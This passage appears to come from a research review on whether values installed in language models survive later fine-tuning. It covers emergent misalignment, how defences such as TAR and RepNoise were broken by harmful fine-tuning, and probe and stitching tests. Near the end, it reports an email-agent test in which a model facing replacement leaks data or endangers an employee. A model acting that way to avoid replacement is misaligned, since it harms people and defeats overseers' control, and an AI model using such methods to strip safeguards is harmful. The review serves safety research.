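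In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare a bounded claim of this kind to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover an hour-long attack or one with better tools.

### Emergent misalignment

Harmful training can also damage values that the trainer never targeted. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers on a general test from 0% to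 40.7%. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The damage varies across test questions. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its activations on those questions before the harmful training. They also found that the training shifted the model's activations in similar directions on the harmful prompts and on the unrelated test questions.

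That fits the persona explanation proposed by OpenAI's researchers and others. A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects among them. Training on reckless financial advice may make the model act more like a generally reckless or malicious character, one that also lies and gives dangerous answers on other subjects. If so, a value can fade even though no training example contradicts it, because the character that the harmful data select doesn't hold that value.

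A test that trains a model on harmful data needs prompts about the subject of that data and prompts about unrelated subjects. If the data dismiss animals' suffering, for example, the tester should measure honesty as well as concern for animals. A developer who has installed concern for animals should also check whether that concern survives training on bad financial advice.

### OpenAI's experiment with bad medical advice

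OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published in June 2026, tested whether value training can limit this spread. The researchers trained a model with RL on a mixture of 95% standard RL data and 5% realistic conversations with a reward for beneficial traits. The conversations covered 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, in 12 domains, including medicine, law and engineering.

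They then fine-tuned this model, and a baseline model that had not been through any RL, to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, using the same harmful data and the same amount of compute for both. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall in the pre-RL baseline | Fall in the model trained on beneficial traits | Second fall as a share of the first |
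|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 | 89% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 70% |
| general misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 | 22% |
| alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 | 15% |
| compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec (its rules for model behaviour) | 0.27 | 0.16 | 59% |

The trait training gave little protection in medicine, the subject of the harmful data. Both models lost most of their HealthBench score, even though the trait training had included medical conversations. But the damage spread less in the trait-trained model, whose average score on the three tests outside medicine fell by 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the baseline.

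Weaker learning from the harmful data probably doesn't explain why the trained model showed less spread. Its medical answers got almost as bad as the baseline's, while its scores on the alignment questions fell by less than a sixth as much. The HealthBench results don't completely rule out weaker learning, because a score already close to zero has little room to fall further, even if one model learned the bad advice more thoroughly.

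The figures are absolute drops, so they depend partly on where each model started. A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't report how many harmful examples the researchers used, how many steps they trained for, or whether they repeated the runs with other seeds. Without measurements throughout training, nobody can tell whether the protection would have lasted through twice as many steps.

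#### What the baseline leaves open

Unlike the baseline, the trained model had been through a large amount of RL, some of which had rewarded beneficial traits. Either the amount of RL or the traits it rewarded could have protected the model. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this and suggest that large amounts of RL may entrench some aligned behaviours whatever the reward. The early delay in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment is a reason to take this suggestion seriously, because the delay didn't depend on the rule against harm.

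For most of its other comparisons, OpenAI used a better baseline, a model with the same amount of RL on the standard mixture alone. In one test of resistance to prompts, a standing instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered this model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144. The same instruction lowered the score of the model trained on beneficial traits only from 0.455 to 0.336. Training on the traits therefore added some resistance to this prompt beyond what ordinary RL provided, but that is weak evidence about resistance to fine-tuning.

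OpenAI had also trained a model that could separate the explanations further. It saw the same conversations as the trait model, but the reward was for general helpfulness, and it did no better than the standard-RL model on ordinary tests. Giving the harmful medical data to all four models would show what did the protecting:

| If this model falls as little as the trait model | The protection probably comes from |
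|---|---|
| standard RL | RL in general |
| RL on the same conversations, rewarded for helpfulness, when standard RL falls further | practice on those conversations |
| neither | the reward for beneficial traits |

Until someone runs these, the experiment is good evidence that a model's earlier training affects how far harmful behavior spreads after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, but weak evidence about which part of the earlier training matters.

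### Training a model to resist tampering

The trait model's resistance was a by-product of training for good behaviour. Other researchers have tried to train resistance directly by simulating the harmful fine-tuning in advance. The best-known early example is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed it mainly to keep dangerous knowledge inaccessible. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough compute for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning.

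TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

In the first term, attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L_safe measures how unsafe that model is, and E averages over several kinds of attack. The second term keeps the released model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance to attack and general ability.

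Each round of training has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure L_safe on the copy, and find the direction in which its weights would have to move to become safer.
3. Apply that change to the original model, together with a change that preserves its general ability.
4. Discard the copy and repeat.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. This makes the method practical to compute but only approximate, because it ignores how a change to the original weights would alter each step of the attack.

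The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply for the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by training the attacked model to spread its predictions widely over the possible next tokens in dangerous text, so that it was close to guessing.

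They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives their biosecurity results, with an older method called RMU for comparison.

| | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| hazardous biology, before attacks | 70.5% | 31.2% | 28.1% |
| hazardous biology, average after 26 attacks | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| general knowledge, before attacks | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.7% |

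Most of TAR's protection remained after fine-tuning, while RMU's nearly vanished, but TAR lowered the general knowledge score by 12.6 points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which are closer to an installed value. After five attacks, the average success rate of jailbreaks was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training, and TAR lowered a score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3.

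These figures are averages over attacks, so they can hide a single attack that succeeds. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported each attack separately, and noted that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that changes few weights and against some learning rates that differed from those used in its training.

### Small changes that broke the defences

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which trains a model's activations on harmful questions to resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

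In their first check, Qi and colleagues tested the released RepNoise model with its developers' own code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. The original code had shuffling switched off, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published figure with shuffling off, then turned it on and ran each attack five times with different seeds. At two learning rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model given the same training. An attacker who failed the first time could therefore have succeeded by trying again. Qi and colleagues found the same problem when they reran three of TAR's own attacks with five seeds each.

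Other changes that sound like technicalities could also make the defences look much weaker:

- a different implementation of the training program, with the same nominal settings;
- a different learning-rate schedule (how the learning rate rises and falls during the run);
- a different prompt template, the fixed text placed around each question during the test.

Unlike the other changes, switching the prompt template leaves the trained weights as they were. If a model answers safely in one format and unsafely in another, it never lost the unsafe behaviour, so the original test measured the format as much as the defence.

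The episode seems to have led to more modest claims. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

#### Training for longer

Even when the seeds and settings are fixed, the length of the attack can still vary. In *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to each of four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Each run lasted three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps, and was repeated at three learning rates. This gave 72 runs on defended models, each with 21 checkpoints, and 12 more on the same models without a defence.

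A judge model scored the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how useful they were for the request. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defences made practically no difference after three passes at the highest learning rate. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

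Results varied a lot elsewhere, as these runs at the highest learning rate show. Capability is the average accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after training | Capability at release | Capability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
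| VAA, Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attack produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one released. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose, but the model lost so much capability that it might have been of little use. VAA on Zephyr-7B is the only clear case of a defence that held, but it made the model much less capable. The defended Zephyr scored 0.425 for capability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one.

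Zloczower and colleagues argue that this pattern follows from how the defences work. They reviewed 15 and found that each is designed against a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Some defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make its general ability collapse if it does. In both cases, the attacker can decide how far to move the weights after the developer has set the protection and released the model. For example, TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, and its objective does not directly require the protection to hold at step 3,000.

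The experiment used one seed per run, one dataset and one training objective. These limits hardly matter for the runs in which a defence failed, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The result for VAA on Zephyr-7B is less certain, since the defence might have failed with another seed or a fourth pass over the data.

#### Searching for the worst settings

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), first released in February, comes closest to measuring W(B) directly. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, against nine ways of altering a model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data to imitate accidental damage. Most of the others fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal representations while it was answering.

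For each combination of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings. The researchers picked the setting that made the model most harmful, excluding any that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

All 21 models exceeded a harmfulness of 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Size gave no protection in a smaller set of trials, where the same attack raised harmfulness to 0.93 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

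TAR did better than the other defended models, lowering the worst case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on lost ability is relative to the model under attack, so it excludes the ability lost to the defence itself. TAR would look worse if ability were measured against the undefended model.

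Some of the top scores among 40 will be due to luck, but luck affects defended and undefended models alike, so it doesn't explain why the defences made so little difference.

Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. On the two chat models, four of the defences changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04.

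### What a fair claim specifies

These results suggest what a developer should report before saying that an installed value resists harmful fine-tuning. For concern for animals, with invented numbers, a fair claim might read:

We fine-tuned the model for up to 3,000 steps on answers that dismiss animals' suffering, using 40 settings with three seeds each. Among models that kept at least 90% of the original model's general ability, the lowest value score was 35. The starting model fell to 10 in its own search with the same budget.

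The claim covers a budget of 3,000 steps and one kind of data. The tester should plot the lowest score found at each budget, because a curve that is still falling at step 3,000 means that an attacker who trained slightly longer would do better. Zloczower and colleagues recall advice from research on attacks against image classifiers, which is to check that doubling the length of an attack no longer makes it more successful.

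A defence's developer can unintentionally tune it to resist known attacks, so someone else should choose some of the attack settings. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result under testing by other teams is several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite.

**Seeds.** If a run breaks the defence with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs with different seeds breaks it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, a tester who tries once will usually conclude that the defence works, but at least one of five runs will break it 67% of the time. Even if all five runs fail to break the defence, that is weak evidence of safety, because the result is consistent, at the 95% level, with a p as high as 0.45.

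The tester should compare the model's capability after the attack with its capability before the defence was added, so that a defence can't score well by damaging the model before the attack. It is better still to report the lowest score on the values test at several levels of remaining capability, since attackers differ in how much capability they'll accept losing.

The control model matters as much here as it does with harmless data, but it may now end below its starting score. If the invented model began at 20, rose to 70 with the value training and fell to 35 after the harmful training, its retained share is 30%. If the control fell from 20 to 10, the controlled share is 50%, because the value training left the model 25 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If the two models end at the same score, as they nearly did on Llama-3.1-8B, the value training gave no protection against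 that amount of harmful training, even if their scores differed earlier.

### Whether a temporary defence is worth having

Defenders can reply that protection doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make an attack more expensive in some cases. If each attempt uses an amount of compute c and succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, an attacker will need c/p on average to succeed. A defence that makes each attempt ten times longer and halves its chance of success multiplies the average compute needed by 20.

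Safeguards also only need to resist removal up to a point. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that an attacker willing to use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute could instead train a model without safeguards. Once removing the safeguards takes that much compute, the released weights give the attacker little advantage.

Current defences are nowhere near that level. A defence that survives several hundred training steps is a real improvement on refusals that ten examples can undo, but running several hundred steps on a small model is still cheap. Open weights also weaken the argument about cost, because only one person has to pay to alter the model, and if they upload it, everyone else gets it for free.

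The reply is stronger when the developer controls the amount of fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can cap the number of steps and inspect the data, so its model only needs to resist harmful training up to that cap. The reply is also stronger for customers who do harm by accident, since they aren't searching for settings that break the model. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, only 2% of the training data was harmful and runs lasted at most 64 steps. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness after this weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength version of the attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with every defence and setting they tried.

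## Telling a lost value from a hidden one

When later training lowers a model's value score to the control model's level, the value may be gone, or the model may still represent everything the value depends on but no longer act on the value. The score can't distinguish these cases, because it reflects only what the model writes and does. Training can also erase part of what a value depends on and leave the rest unused.

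A few examples might bring back a hidden value, but a developer has to install a lost one again, perhaps with as much data as the first time. The difference also matters for predicting what the model will do next, because a hidden value could return under a different prompt or after more training on something else. Hidden behaviour that a developer wants to get rid of could return in the same way. Huang and colleagues warn against auditing a model by its behaviour alone. After they trained misaligned models back to normal, a few steps of bad training brought the misalignment back.

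### Behaviour can fade long before representations

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, compared how quickly models stop producing a form with how quickly they lose the ability to interpret it. They pretrained models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several equivalent forms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those forms. The models soon stopped producing the omitted forms. But when an omitted form appeared earlier in a text, they still interpreted it correctly and predicted what should follow. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

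Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how changes to the weights add up. With Adam, a common training algorithm, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If every step pushes the weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels out and the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore about

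D/η with a steady push, and (D/η)² with random pushes

When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate η, the time for the behaviour to fade scaled as 1/η and the time for the representations to fade scaled as 1/η². At a third of the learning rate, the behaviour takes three times as many steps to fade and the representations take nine times as many, so an ability stays present but unused for longer.

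They found a similar gap in a model pretrained on English and French and then trained only on English. Well before step 100, the model had nearly stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. The model recovered French immediately if the language returned to the training data before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily after that. In two small coding models, the gap appeared only in limited cases. These experiments show that training can hide an ability, such as grammar or French, without erasing it, but they don't show that values fade in the same way.

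### A probe fitted before the later training

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from a model's activations. To check whether later training has removed that information, the tester can:

1. collect prompts that call for the value and similar prompts that don't, and set some of each aside for testing;
2. run the installed model on the remaining prompts and record its activations h at one layer and one token;
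3. find weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b high for prompts that call for the value and low for the others;
4. run the later model on the test prompts and calculate w·h + b from its activations, leaving w and b unchanged.

The separation between the two groups is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Comparing it before and after the later training shows how much remains. Leaving the probe unchanged (frozen) matters because a newly fitted probe might detect the information in a different form, which the rest of the model may not be able to use in the same way.

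Cao, Lyu and colleagues used this method in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using 200 steps of LoRA on one of five harmless datasets, such as Alpaca or school mathematics. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

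They probed for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after it to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model generates the first word of its answer at that second position.

At the end of the request, all 138 versions kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained just before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87).

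For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, this request scored 1.02 just before the answer. After training on Alpaca, the request scored 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After training on mathematics, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

#### Which changed first

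Cao and colleagues also took measurements during 40 of the LoRA runs. These are the medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals:

| Training steps | Separation left at the end of the request | Separation left just before the answer | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 25 | 101% | 50% | 9 points |
| 50 | 101% | 46% | 18 points |
| 100 | 102% | 46% | 20 points |
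| 200 | 102% | 45% | 22 points |

By step 25, the separation just before the answer had fallen most of the way, while compliance had risen less than halfway to its final level. The internal change may therefore have caused the weaker refusals, but the order alone doesn't prove it. Refusals could have begun to weaken gradually at the same time as the separation began to fall, with the judge's verdicts changing only later.

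#### What could mislead a probe

The results were near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the probe could use differences in style as well as harmfulness. On requests from other sources, the probe was less accurate even before fine-tuning. The versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request.

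Fine-tuning also disturbs the activations just before the answer in ways unrelated to harm. A control probe that distinguished long requests from short ones kept only 58% of its separation there in versions with weakened refusals, and 72% in the others. The separation by harmfulness changed more closely in step with refusal than the separation by length did.

A frozen probe can also exaggerate a loss. When Cao and colleagues fitted new probes to the versions with weakened refusals, the median separation just before the answer was 67% of the original, compared with 38% for the frozen probes, so some of the information had changed form without disappearing.

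The opposite error is possible if the value came from training on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. An AI agent that could inspect these shifts identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. The shifts mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the training data. A probe meant to detect concern for animals might therefore detect only that the model was trained on thousands of documents about animals. Including prompts that mention animals but don't involve their welfare, such as one asking which land animal is fastest, would help rule this out.

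### Activations from an earlier checkpoint

Activation stitching tests whether the last layers of a later model can still use what the first layers of an earlier checkpoint computed. The tester runs both models on the same prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaces the later model's activations with the earlier model's. The rest of the later model then produces the next token. The tester repeats this for each token of the answer, then runs the test again at other layers. A stitch near the end reveals little, because the earlier model has already done almost all the computation.

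In November 2026, Sharma and Trivedi's *Representational Inertia* tested this on many pairs of checkpoints. The experiment closest to a lost value used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Of its answers to general questions, 35.6% were misaligned. Stitching in activations from the original chat model about 40% of the way through the layers reduced this to 5.0%. The quality of its medical advice recovered only partly, to 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the original.

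They also inserted activations from base models into six models trained to be safe. As the insertion point moved to deeper layers, refusals of harmful requests fell to almost zero in two of the models and by about half in three. The sixth model's refusal rate ended near that of its base model, which already refused often. Random noise of the same size as the inserted change had no effect, and activations from unrelated text produced gibberish, so the reversal depended on using the base model's activations for the same prompt.

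Later layers can still work with an earlier model's activations long after behaviour has changed, which Sharma and Trivedi call representational inertia. The stitch itself supplies much of the earlier computation, so this inertia doesn't show that the later model still contains it.

In one of their own checks, the researchers used a model that developers had trained with RMU to forget hazardous biology, which left it with 31% accuracy on four-option questions. Inserting activations from the original model raised this to 63%. The researchers then gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order and inserted its activations into the unlearned model. The unlearned model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 61% of the time and the letter correct in its own version only 13% of the time, so the original model had been supplying the answers.

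Some knowledge survived, however. The RMU model's accuracy rose from 31% to 49% when Sharma and Trivedi removed a single direction from its activations, using no information from the original model.

The tester can also stitch in the opposite direction, joining the first layers of the later model to the last layers of the installed model. If the value reappears, the later model's first layers still provide what the installed model's last layers need to produce it. In the experiments on medical advice, stitching in this direction produced misalignment only when most of the layers came from the misaligned model. The misaligned model's early activations could still support good behaviour, though the original model's layers produced that behaviour. In either direction, the installed model supplies part of the computation, so the value's reappearance can't show that the later model still has all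 of it.

The layer at which a stitch reverses a behaviour isn't a simple measure of durability either. Sharma and Trivedi taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse, then stitched in the base model's activations. Refusals fell by half at layers 12 to 20 of 32 when the model had been trained with LoRA, but only at layer 30 or 31, or not at all, when all its weights had been trained on the same data.

### Relearning speed

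If later training has only hidden a value, the model should relearn it faster than a model that never had it. The test has four steps:

1. Make copies of the later model and the control model.
2. Check that their value scores are about equal, and if they aren't, use checkpoints at which they are.
3. Train both on the same small set of examples of the value, scoring them every few steps on a held-out test.
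4. Record how many steps each takes to reach a target score.

The result can be expressed as a saving:

saving = 1 − N_later / N_control

where each N is a number of steps. If the later model needs 40 steps and the control needs 160, the saving is 75%. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of score matching in the experiments described earlier, where models relearned faster after longer original training.

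*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows why the control matters. The researchers edited a model to stop it from reciting a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret returned in one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited, and a probe could still read it perfectly. They reasonably conclude that the edit hadn't removed the secret. But they don't report how many steps a model that had never learned the secret would need, and a short piece of text may be quick to learn anyway. When they trained the edited model on related text that didn't include the secret, the secret hadn't returned after 50 steps. A model can therefore relearn a hidden memory quickly from the right data without recovering it during training on related text.

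A model could also relearn a value faster because it has retained the wording of the original examples. To reduce this problem, the tester can retrain the value with a new kind of example. If the original documents were reports about farms, the retraining could use a few conversations about pets, and the held-out test could ask for plans for laboratories. Adding a control model that once learned an unrelated value from similar documents also helps, as in the RL tests.

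Slow relearning is weak evidence that a value is gone, because long training can make a model harder to train in general. Still, the number of relearning steps is useful to a developer who only wants to know how much training a repair will take.

### An edit that stayed while its effect faded

A tester might hope to skip these checks by looking for the installed change in the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, published in August 2026, show why this can fail. They started with five chat models that refused 90% of harmful requests on average. For each one, they found a direction d in the activations that was associated with refusing, then edited the weights to remove or weaken whatever the model wrote along it. For a weight matrix W and a direction of length 1, the full version of the edit is

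W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

The edit reduced the average refusal rate to 6%. After SFT on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, the rate rose to 61%. Averaged across the models, the edit lost 69% of its effect, but the training reversed less than 1% of the edit's change to the weights. The training changed the weights more along d than along random directions, but the pattern it added was almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed, so the models were apparently refusing by a different mechanism.

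Glass and colleagues also applied RLHF to copies of the edited models, and refusals stayed at 7%. This run used different data and settings, so it doesn't show that RLHF preserves edits better than SFT. In the SFT runs, another edit, which made answers shorter, lasted better. It kept 73% of its effect on average, though this varied widely between models. The training data had little that opposed this edit.

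A developer who installs a value by editing weights can therefore lose the behaviour even though the edit remains almost intact. The experiment also suggests that the original edit had hidden the refusals without erasing them, since so few examples brought them back. But Glass and colleagues didn't give the same training to a model that had never learned to refuse, so it's hard to tell how much the earlier learning helped. They also didn't trace the new mechanism behind the refusals or test whether repeating the edit would block it.

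### Why a readable concept is not a surviving value

Cao and colleagues' results show that the fine-tuned models can still tell that a request is harmful, but not that a commitment to refusing it survives underneath. To refuse harmful requests, a model needs both the concept of a harmful request and a disposition to refuse when it recognizes one, and it can have the concept without the disposition.

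Cao and colleagues cite work showing that harmfulness can be read from a base model's activations before any safety training. If a concept was readable before the value training, finding it after later fine-tuning can't show that the value survived. The same applies to concern for animals. A model planning a fish farm may represent that crowding stresses the fish because stress affects how many survive, whether or not it treats their suffering as a reason against the plan. A tester should therefore also fit a probe to the model as it was before the value training. If that probe works too, the frozen probe is tracking something that the value training didn't add.

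The evidence from Cao and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning weakened the model's disposition to refuse. Before any fine-tuning, they tried their probes on harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. Probes reading the activations just before the answer flagged 47% to 83% of these requests as harmful, while those reading the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6%. So the activations just before the answer seem to reflect the model's inclination to refuse, and the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank there after fine-tuning. Some of the inclination remained, since the probes there still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost without error.

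To justify the stronger claim that the value is still there, a tester would have to restore it using only what the later model retains. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the harmfulness that is still readable at the end of the request can be used to restore refusal. A tester could strengthen the activations that represent harmfulness, using only directions found in the later model, and check whether the model starts refusing again. It should also refuse new kinds of harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

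This test also needs a control, because the intervention might create a disposition to refuse where none existed. The control is a model that had the later training but never the safety training, and it gets the same intervention. If refusals rise from 10% to 60% in the model that had both and from 10% to 55% in the control, the intervention itself probably produced most of the increase. If refusals in the control rise only to 15%, something specific to the safety training must have survived.

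None of these experiments included that comparison for a value. Sharma and Trivedi came closest when they recovered some of the forgotten biology using only the RMU model's own activations, but they tested knowledge, which a model can have without being disposed to act on it.

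## How the way a value is installed affects its durability

To compare ways of installing a value, a tester can install the same value in copies of one model by different methods, give every copy the same later training, and measure how much of the value remains in each. Most tests so far have instead kept the installed value fixed and varied the later training.

As earlier sections described, LoRA and full-weight installations survived harmless training about equally well, and models trained on documents about Claude's constitution kept their advantage through RL that rewarded harmlessness. Other experiments vary when the data first appear in training, what the data contain, or the training objective.

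### Seeing the data during pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest comparison in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, though they studied skills and kinds of text, not values. They trained small models in three stages, first on a large collection of web text, then on a target dataset of up to 300 million tokens, such as text about music, and finally on a third dataset, such as text about chemistry. Most of the models had 135 million parameters, and a second set had about a billion.

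In the first experiment, the models differed only in how much of the music text they had seen during pretraining: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. The second stage continued until the loss on held-out music text stopped improving, when the models predicted music text almost equally well. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining predicted it better. Comparing the models only before the chemistry training would have missed this difference.

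A short run of later training may be enough to show which method is better. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of installing the music text at the larger size, then trained on instruction data. The ranking of the methods appeared very early in that later training and held to the end.

#### The same data, divided differently

The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, which might explain their advantage. A second experiment controlled for this by showing every model the music text exactly once, split between pretraining and the second stage. Moving more of the text into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the second stage but better after the chemistry training. So a developer with limited data has to trade some performance at release for performance that better survives later training, or the reverse.

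How much of the data to move into pretraining is less clear. Feng and colleagues report that retention improved consistently as the pretraining share rose, which would favour putting all the data there, but they also conclude that the best division lies between the extremes. This makes sense if the model's score on release matters too. The best division then depends on how much of that score the developer will give up for better retention.

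#### Why early exposure might help

Their explanation comes from a simplified two-layer network. Suppose the strength of a feature is w = ab, where a is a weight in one layer and b a weight in the other. The gradients are

∂L/∂a = b · ∂L/∂w and ∂L/∂b = a · ∂L/∂w

If a and b are both zero, both gradients are zero, and the feature can never grow. A model that saw no music in pretraining has no features specific to music. In the second stage, it can get better at music only by changing features it also uses for other text, and the chemistry training then changes those features again. A model that saw some music early has features specific to music. Chemistry text doesn't activate them, so the chemistry training doesn't change them.

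The theory may apply less well to values. Ordinary web text contains a lot about animal suffering, so a base model probably has the relevant features before anyone tries to install concern for animals. Later training on general helpfulness may well activate the same features as the value, in which case early exposure would protect the value less.

Feng and colleagues found some evidence in a larger model, the public 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They trained it on chemistry text and measured how much worse it became at predicting each of 50,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. It forgot examples that had been familiar to its base model about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones, even when the fine-tuned model had predicted both equally well before the chemistry training. This is only a correlation, and familiar examples may differ from the rest in other ways that explain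 it.

In all of these experiments, the later training was SFT and the measure was loss, meaning how well a model predicts held-out text. A model could predict compassionate text well and still not write any when a user asks about pest control. The results are also less consistent for instruction data, which is closer to behaviour than music data is. At a billion parameters, early exposure did not noticeably improve retention of one instruction dataset, though it did for a newer mixture that included safety examples.

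### Documents first, then examples

A developer who can't repeat pretraining can add documents in midtraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, the developer's written account of how the model should behave and why. They then trained the models with SFT on conversations that followed the spec.

The documents are meant to determine which value a model learns from conversations that fit more than one. In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a concern for affordability. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences.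 The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

They also wrote a spec about accepting replacement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Training Qwen3-32B on documents and then conversations reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 54% to 7%. Training on conversations alone (SFT) reduced it to 14%, even when they included written reasoning, but matched the combined method when there were enough of these conversations.

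#### What remained after harmless training

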